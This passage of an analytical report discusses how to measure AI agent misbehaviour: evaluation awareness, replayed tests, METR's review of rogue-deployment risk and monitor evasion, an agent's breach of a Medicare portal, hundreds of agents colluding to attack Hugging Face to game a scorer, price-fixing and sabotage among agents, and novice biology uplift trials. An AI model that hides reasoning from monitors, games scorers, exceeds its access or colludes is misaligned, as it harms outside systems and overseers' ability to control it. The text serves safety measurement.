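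The unit of an incident rate also matters. One incident per 100,000 runs means one every 8,300 hours or so if each run lasts five minutes, but one every 800,000 hours if each lasts eight hours. A company that publishes a rate should give both the number of runs and the total hours.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never on those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in 0.2% of tests and 1.9% of real tasks. The tests would understate the rate in real use almost tenfold.

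Measured awareness of being tested depends heavily on the method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured it in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in two ways. When they showed the model finished transcripts and asked which were tests, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. They also searched its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and found awareness of being tested in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming and 0.018% of real conversations. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so counts based on written reasoning are probably too low.

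Newer models show more evaluation awareness, meaning signs that they recognise they are being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November and quoted by TheZvi, reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model performed about as well on most tests of whether it acts as intended, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Since it also recognises more tests, the same score is now weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was in September.

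Models sometimes behave worse when they know they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what the model guesses the test is for. For example, a model might push past a warning if it thinks the test is about overcoming obstacles. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test could rank them. But awareness of testing can make a score either too high or too low, so adding a fixed margin can't correct for it.

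A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that GPT-6 Astra might be faking good behaviour, and that even a model that wasn't faking could pass many of OpenAI's published tests without being safe. Scores alone can't show whether a model is faking, because one that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get the same score as one that behaves well everywhere.

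### Replaying real work

Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognize by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. A new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it. This method also gives a realistic mix of requests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

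The forecasts were useful but imprecise. For the kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half between models, replaying predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in seven. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would not change. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which engineers can reduce.

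OpenAI used the same method before releasing GPT-6 Astra, with simulated versions of the agents' tools and 54,218 past tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, or about one run in 1,600 and one in 740. Serious misbehaviour meant acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra for help with duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

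Allowing only for chance, Astra's rate could be anywhere from about one in 2,300 to one in 1,100. A bigger uncertainty is how much the monitor missed. It judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, the two models' true rates would be equal only if it caught about 42% of Astra's. I think a drop that large is unlikely, so Astra probably behaved better on these tasks, though perhaps by less than the flags suggest.

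Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check can't remove cases where a model recognised the simulation but didn't mention it.

### What METR examined inside four companies

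METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the broadest outside look so far at how AI companies use their own models internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

METR asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would fail to stop them). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. In its June summary, METR added that agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size if the company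 had actively investigated. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR's evidence on motive came largely from public incident reports, cases that companies had described to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks. METR found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" deceived people or overstepped their permission to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. These incidents are good evidence of the kinds of misbehaviour that occur, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because they have no common denominator.

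METR found that company monitors caught many harmful acts but varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving model, could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

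That reassurance may not last. Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI, told Transformer that he was "deeply worried" about the decline in how well people can monitor models through their reasoning, and said this monitoring had no good substitute. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, has warned that a model design that does more of its reasoning internally, without text, could destroy this kind of monitoring, according to Forkast. But Forkast also reports that monitors that see only a model's actions do better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

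The pilot's terms limit what readers can infer. Any company could withdraw without METR announcing it, so readers can't know whether one with worse results dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise their private information, and METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer disclosure rules for later rounds. It tentatively planned the next round for late 2026.

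### What zero incidents can show

When reviewers find no incidents, the true rate could still be above zero. Suppose each run has the same independent chance p of an incident. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, reviewers would therefore need about 300,000 runs with no incident.

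In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 staff tasks, the monitor never flagged Astra at a higher severity level reserved for acts that belong to a broader plan against the user's or company's interests. The upper bound on the rate is 3/54,218, or about one in 18,000. At that rate, a company that ran ten million similar tasks would have about 550 such events. I expect the true number to be much lower, but these data can't exclude 550.

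If a monitor catches only a share d of incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d), where n is the number of runs with no detected incidents. If d is 60%, 300,000 such runs rule out only rates above one in 60,000.

Correlation between runs loosens it too. A hundred runs by one user, on the same project and with the same permissions, contain less information than a hundred runs by different users. A standard approximation from survey statistics replaces n with

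n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per user and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike one user's runs are. If 3,000 users contribute 100 runs each and ρ is 0.1, the 300,000 runs count as only about 27,500.

| 300,000 runs with no incident found | Equivalent number of perfectly reviewed, independent runs | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, nothing missed | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
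| Independent runs, 40% of incidents missed | 180,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 100 runs per user, nothing missed | 27,500 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 100 runs per user, 40% of incidents missed | 16,500 | 1 in 5,500 |

Taking only one run from each user largely solves the correlation problem and takes little extra work. Spreading the sample over several months also helps, because one faulty tool or software update can affect many users at once.

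Missed detections are harder to measure. According to AiNews, OpenAI's monitor identified every incident that people had reported, but this tests the monitor only on incidents that somebody had noticed. Reading a sample of unflagged runs doesn't help much either. If people read 3,000 of them and find no incidents, they can conclude only that the rate of missed incidents is probably below one in 1,000, using the 3/n rule.

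A better method is to plant staged incidents among the real runs and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 90 of 100, its true detection rate for incidents of that kind is probably at least 82%. Evaluators would have to repeat this for each new model. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one while another model monitored them. Detection depended on the relative strength of the two models. Staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones, so this method probably overestimates the detection rate.

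Even a perfect monitor can miss rare failures if it reviews too few conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a review of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. They suggest sampling more heavily from situations in which failure is likely, then correcting for the oversampling when calculating the failure rate. This requires some idea of which situations are risky, which is hardest to have for a new kind of failure.

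### The Medicare portal

An Australian case shows how long an incident can be absent from the count. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and texts released in parliament:

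- By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September, another 29 days later, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next day.
- On 15 September the agency confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline.
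- On 19 September the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

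Even an honest July report on OpenAI's June incidents would have omitted this one. OpenAI began its review only after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, so without that attack the breach might have gone unnoticed for longer. Published rates therefore need a cut-off date and later revisions, like economic statistics.

The rate of one breach in billions of runs is almost meaningless, because outsiders don't know how many of those runs could reach the internet or what share of breaches the review would have caught.

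People could also disagree about the numerator, the number of incidents. OpenAI spoke of activity involving several Australian government sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agents' contact with three other sites appeared "entirely normal". Depending on the definition, this was four incidents, or one, or none if only the exposure of patient records counts.

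### A count with a denominator

OpenAI's replayed tasks are graded "made only by the developer". A search up to early December 2026 found no public rate of serious misbehaviour, at any company, that was based on a random sample of real runs and reviewed by outsiders, so that measurement is provisionally graded "never made". Without it, companies and their critics rely on overall judgment. In November, Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2. TheZvi tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but called such assessments ultimately "a function of vibes".

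The measurement would need four things:

1. *A shared definition of an incident.* One version is "an agent knowingly exceeds its permission, or hides or misreports something important, in a way that a reasonable user would strongly object to". METR already places incidents on two scales, for overreach and deceptiveness. Reviewers should record actual harm separately, because a serious breach can do little damage by luck. They should also count attempts that a safeguard blocked.
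2. *A random sample.* It should cover internal work, customer sessions, and any training or test run that can reach outside systems. The Medicare agent was taking a test, so a sample of customer sessions alone would have missed it. Each group needs its own rate.
3. *Independent review.* An outsider should draw the sample, plant the staged incidents and check the company's verdicts without seeing them first.
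4. *Publication with denominators.* For each group, the company should publish the incidents, runs, hours, detection rate, excluded traffic and upper bound.

People can't read all 300,000 runs, which would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each and cost $5 million at $100 an hour. If a monitor flagged 1% of the runs for people to read, the reading would take 500 hours and cost $50,000. Computing, staged incidents and legal work would add to this, but the total would still be low enough to repeat the count for every major model.

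Privacy may be a harder obstacle than money. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. We can therefore learn little from their ChatGPT rates about agents working for businesses, where a mistake might do the most harm. Adding those sessions could mean breaking promises to customers or asking thousands of them for consent. Internal sessions are difficult to include for a different reason, because they can reveal unreleased models and research plans.

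As a compromise, the reviewer could write the grading rules and the company could run them on its own machines. The reviewer would see the counts and a redacted set of flagged runs. This protects most of the data, but redaction can remove the context that shows whether the user had approved an action. The reviewer also has to trust that the company ran the right program on the right sample. For internal sessions, embedded assessors could read the originals on site. Anthropic's terms for METR exclude customer data, so customer sessions would still need the compromise or new terms. Publishing the counts doesn't require revealing how an agent got past a monitor.

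Outsiders can start measuring misbehaviour without a company's permission by replaying public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. For misbehaviour that graders normally judge from a model's reasoning, the error grew from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold when graders couldn't see that reasoning, as outsiders usually can't. The method is accurate enough to find large differences between chatbots. It doesn't work for agents yet, because no one has validated a public collection of agent sessions in the same way.

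The quickest way to learn more about how often agents misbehave is probably to ask developers for numbers their monitors already produce. A funder or legislator could ask how many serious flags the monitor raised last quarter, how many of those flags human reviewers confirmed, how many runs and hours it monitored, and what share of staged incidents it caught.

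## What happens when many AI agents interact

A rate of misbehaviour per run describes one agent working on one task. Companies now run thousands of agents at once, many of them copies of the same model. These agents can share files, give each other instructions and make the same mistake at the same time. An evaluator who tests them one at a time will not observe these behaviours.

### One failure rate, very different risks

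Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any hour. On average, one agent fails per hour. The company's risk still depends on how the failures are related:

- If they are independent, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. More than five agents fail together less than once in a thousand hours.
- If they are perfectly correlated, the chance of any failure is only 0.1%, but then all 1,000 agents fail at once.
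- If a tenth of each agent's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty update, the chance of at least one failure is about 59%. All 1,000 fail together about once in 10,000 hours, or every 14 months.

Tests of single agents would show a 0.1% failure rate in all three cases. The company could run the third system for a year, see an average of about one failure per hour, and wrongly conclude that failures were independent. Staff who can easily repair one agent an hour may be unable to cope when a thousand fail together.

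The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions both correlated failure and collusion as concerns. Agents collude when they cooperate against the interests of the people they work for. Collusion makes failure probabilities harder to calculate because agents can change each other's chance of failing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what happened.

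On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its production systems. They were trying to get passing scores on tasks they couldn't solve, and seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

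The first agent passed its notes to a newer one that had the same task and a much larger budget. The successor then organised hundreds of others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often delegated parts. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this organiser. Some agents sought out others that had little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

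The agents also shared a false belief. Within hours, they found a shortcut that would have earned full marks, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for using it. OpenAI had no such check. An agent working alone with this belief might only have wasted its own budget. On the board, the belief gave hundreds of agents a reason to look for ways around the check, and the attack grew out of that search.

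On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced each other and how much they made the same choice independently. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, so nobody can say how far the attack would otherwise have gone.

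### Which tests could have foreseen it

Some of the evidence already existed. OpenAI reports that agents in training began leaving notes for each other in May and that an internal team noticed later that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the on-call team said there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the communication was, and another test might not have helped unless its result had reached them.

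A propensity evaluation of a single agent could probably have predicted the first steps. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An evaluator who gave one agent an impossible task and plenty of time might well have seen it cheat and probe its surroundings.

OpenAI did not build a test for attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym until after the incident. In preliminary results, adding the instructions and software that customers' agents use made these attacks more than 100 times less frequent. A test of the customer product alone could therefore have missed most of the danger in OpenAI's research setup.

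A count of unauthorised messages during training could also have given a warning, provided it tracked the serious ones separately. When OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs afterwards, it found that the overall rate of such messages was fairly steady, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, had risen sharply.

No test of a single agent could have shown the recruiting, the division of work or the rush to join, because these require other agents. Outside evaluators couldn't have tested the research model without OpenAI's help, and even METR couldn't query it during the investigation.

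OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this claim already knowing what to look for. A better check would be to stage a different kind of group misbehaviour and see whether the monitoring detects it.

### Nine benchmarks out of 40

Prandi and colleagues' audit of question sets found nothing on collusion, but benchmarks for agents cover it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. In nine of them, the main danger comes from interaction between agents.

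Li and colleagues rate this coverage as high based on the number of benchmarks, but warn that such counts often overstate how deeply benchmarks test a risk. Of all 40 benchmarks, 34 run in simplified sandboxes and 26 give agents only a fixed set of tools. A benchmark with fixed tools and an official communication channel can test whether agents misuse that channel, but not whether they would build their own, as OpenAI's agents did.

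Choosing a model by its benchmark score is risky even for single agents. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 1 means identical rankings. None of the four was among the nine benchmarks that focus on interaction, so we don't know whether those nine produce more similar rankings.

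### When every agent follows its instructions

A group of agents can fail even if each agent does what it was told. Suppose a company lets each customer-service agent give a customer up to $50 in credit, with a total limit of $100 per customer. Three agents that each give the same customer $50 stay within their own limits, but the $150 total exceeds the company's. A measure of completed tasks wouldn't show the problem either, because the customer is satisfied.

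Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five small simulated workplaces to test for failures like this. They record separately whether the group broke a rule, whether a later step caught the problem and whether the agents finished the task. They count a failure as an interaction failure only if the record contains evidence that contact between agents contributed to it, and they found such failures repeatedly. Because the researchers designed the workplaces to make these failures possible, a company can't use their results to estimate how often its own agents will fail this way, but it could model its own rules in the same format.

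Conflicting instructions can turn AI agents against each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. In runs with every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. A test with one copy would have shown only whether it could rewrite the program.

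Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell goods in a simulated market, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's public prices to the penny when they had no private channel, so banning private messages would not have prevented the collusion.

### Three quantities to report regularly

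The 2026 reports from OpenAI and Anthropic contain useful one-off results on groups of agents, but no regular measurements of the quantities someone would need to decide how many agents to run.

One missing measurement is how the failure rate changes with the number of agents. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together for 12 hours. For two older models, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the shared program fell steeply as the groups grew. Most newer models avoided this by having each agent work mainly on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared a lot of code and still got most changes accepted. A test with ten agents would have poorly predicted how 80 copies of the older models would do. But a rejected code change is usually harmless, so someone should repeat the experiment and count serious failures.

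*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and found that the kind of failure depends on group size. Among failed runs with seven agents, 37.3% involved a failure to recover after reaching an unknown state, compared with 20.9% of other failed runs. Because the analysis covers only failed runs, these figures don't show whether larger groups fail more often.

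The second quantity is the correlation between the behavior of copies of one model. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch. In another, agents sent 2.4 million job requests to a shared system, and it accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on the same model.

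An evaluator could measure how correlated two copies' failures are by giving both the same large set of varied tasks. If each copy fails on 10% of tasks and the failures are independent, both will fail on 1%. If both fail on 6%, the correlation is (0.06 − 0.01)/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.56. Some of this correlation would come from tasks that are hard for any model. Repeating the test with one copy and a different model would show how much a company could reduce the risk of shared failures by mixing models.

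The third is how readily a behaviour spreads from one agent to others. The rise from 20% to over 90% at Hugging Face comes from a single incident, and agents joined just as the attack began to work. Anthropic tested how well agents resist false information by having one of four sources lie to them. When that source lied most often, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The test measured how far one lying source can mislead an agent, but not whether the agent would pass the falsehood on.

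Research on correlation and spread may exist elsewhere, possibly under other names. A funder should commission a full search before grading either measurement "never made".

### An experiment on spread

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads by R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The same number would be useful for AI agents. Suppose each agent that breaks a rule leads, on average, R others to break it. If R is below 1, one rule-breaker results in an average of 1/(1 − R) rule-breakers, including itself, which is ten when R is 0.9. If R is 1.5, an outbreak that takes hold in a group of 1,000 reaches about 580 agents. A modest change in a model could therefore turn a minor problem into one that affects most of the group. These figures assume that every agent is equally likely to influence every other, which is only approximately true of real groups.

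An evaluator could estimate R for a public model like this:

1. Put 50 copies in a closed environment with no outside network. Give each its own task, some of them impossible, and let them all use a shared message board.
2. Add a file that appears to contain answers, and forbid the agents to open it. The file is fake, so opening it does no harm.
3. Script one extra agent to announce on the board that it has opened the file and found it useful. In half the groups, have it post something neutral instead.
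4. Count how many agents open the file in each group, and record which messages they had read first.
5. Run 30 groups of each kind.

The evaluator needs the groups with neutral posts for comparison. Copies of one model might all open the file because they tend to respond alike, and without those groups the evaluator would mistake this similarity for behavior spreading from one agent to another.

Suppose almost no agents open the file in the neutral groups, and an average of four do in the others. Counting the scripted agent, the total is five, so R is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. With 30 groups, the margin of error on that total would be about 3.6 agents, which puts R between roughly 0.3 and 0.9. This estimate is imprecise, but it would show that the behaviour spreads and probably dies out without taking over the group.

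The experiment needs 3,000 agent runs. In an Anthropic experiment, 45 agents searching together for software flaws produced 27 million tokens, or about 600,000 per agent. At that rate, this experiment would need 1.8 billion tokens and cost $45,000 at an assumed $25 per million. The agents would also have to read the board and their own files repeatedly, so a budget of $100,000 to $200,000 is safer. A program can detect which agents opened the file, so the evaluator avoids most of the cost of interpreting transcripts. METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access to analyse the Hugging Face incident, and still had to rely on AI agents that made mistakes.

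The agents might recognise the test and leave the file alone, or they might open it because they assume it is harmless. Varying the tasks and the forbidden action would help show whether the result depends on this setup. Larger groups would also be worth testing, since 50 agents may not develop the organisers and recruiters that appeared among 1,200.

Any third-party evaluator with enough money could run this test on public models, but only developers can arrange it for unreleased ones. OpenAI has said it will expand its evaluations of how agents interact, so a funder could ask it to include this test and publish R for each new model.

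## Effects on people that only studies with people can show

Researchers have to study users to find out how AI helps or harms them, though they can measure how AI agents influence each other without human participants.

In biology, many tests still measure only what the model can do. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three that OpenAI reported in November, in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, develops computational methods, or carries out simulated laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another benchmark that month, with 100 tasks on interpreting laboratory data. None of these tests can show whether a novice with the model would get further than a novice without it, which a company also needs to know when deciding how tightly to restrict biology questions.

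### Why a model's score is a poor guide

On the Virology Capabilities Test, where leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI models scored 28% and the latest models on their own scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices had older models, which probably explains part of the gap. But models working alone also often beat the novices who were using them in the study that produced the 28%, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

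Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, so the result depends heavily on a few individuals. It also doesn't show whether anyone could do the work in a laboratory, where someone who knows the correct answer can still fail by contaminating the sample.

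*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although harder ones still distinguish between models. Low scores gave some reassurance when models did worse than experts. Models now often do better than experts, but their scores don't show how much of that ability a novice could use.

### A trial with 153 novices

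The non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial on this question in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*:

1. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI.
2. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.
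3. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and a list of available materials, but no instructions.
4. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

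The AI group did better on some intermediate measures. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a modest decrease, no effect and a large increase.

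Participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for the trial. Between the second week and the last, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

### What the trial rules out

The trial's results suggest that a very large effect is unlikely for novices who use mid-2025 models as the participants did. On the pooled estimate, AI probably did not raise success at a typical task by more than about 2.6 times. But the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

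The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a working laboratory and materials, which someone acting secretly would have to obtain. But they had only eight weeks and no human help, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. We can learn little from the trial about people who already have laboratory skills.

Researchers also disagree about why AI didn't help more. One explanation is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that this barrier is weaker than many assume, because a beginner can learn basic techniques in weeks, and only skills such as diagnosing unfamiliar failures take years. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group mastered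 cell culture, far more than the researchers had expected, but very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

Bad advice from the models is another explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for a task that involved assembling DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 used a workable combination of materials and a workable method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, so poor manual technique explains less of the failure than it first seemed.

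People who spotted the right materials may also have been better at lab work, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have led 41% of the others to succeed. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, a new trial could have a different result.

The UK AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. In its tests, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This is compatible with the trial's result, because someone who can write a feasible protocol may still be unable to carry it out. The institute also said that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model. To compare that statement with the trial, one would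 need to know how many novices tried, how many succeeded, and how many similar people succeeded without AI.

### How many people a trial needs

To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a rise from 5% to 10%:

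- p₁(1 − p₁) = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
- p₂(1 − p₂) = 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09
- n = 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 431

Such a trial needs about 430 people in each group, or 860 in total, which is more than five times as many as Active Site had. Larger effects take far fewer people:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 5% | 20% | 72 |
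| 5% | 25% | 46 |

The formula is slightly optimistic for the smallest groups, so a careful planner would add some people.

Active Site's trial was too small because its planners expected much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Seventy-five people in each group would have been enough for those rates. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%.

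The right size for a trial depends on the decision it will inform. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. A trial with 50 or 60 people in each group could detect a fivefold effect, so a funder who mainly wants to detect large effects can run small trials and repeat them often. Someone who would tighten safeguards because of a twofold effect needs the 860 people.

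A study also needs fewer people if it measures a more common outcome. Detecting the difference seen in cell culture, from 55.3% to 68.8%, would take about 200 people in each group. But success at one basic task is weaker evidence of whether someone could finish the whole sequence.

### Results about last year's models

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months later. Preparation had taken even longer. According to a post by one of the trial's authors, published by METR (2026), the trial took a team of four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

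Participants received two new models during the trial, GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final days. This kept the trial realistic, but the result applies to a changing mixture of models. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, based on interviews with 16 people who have run such experiments, finds that this problem recurs because the standard methods for establishing cause and effect are poorly suited to AI systems that keep changing.

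A search up to early December 2026 found no public results from a randomised laboratory trial in which novices used 2026 models. The measurement is graded "made once, on models now outdated" for mid-2025 models and, provisionally, "never made" for 2026 models.

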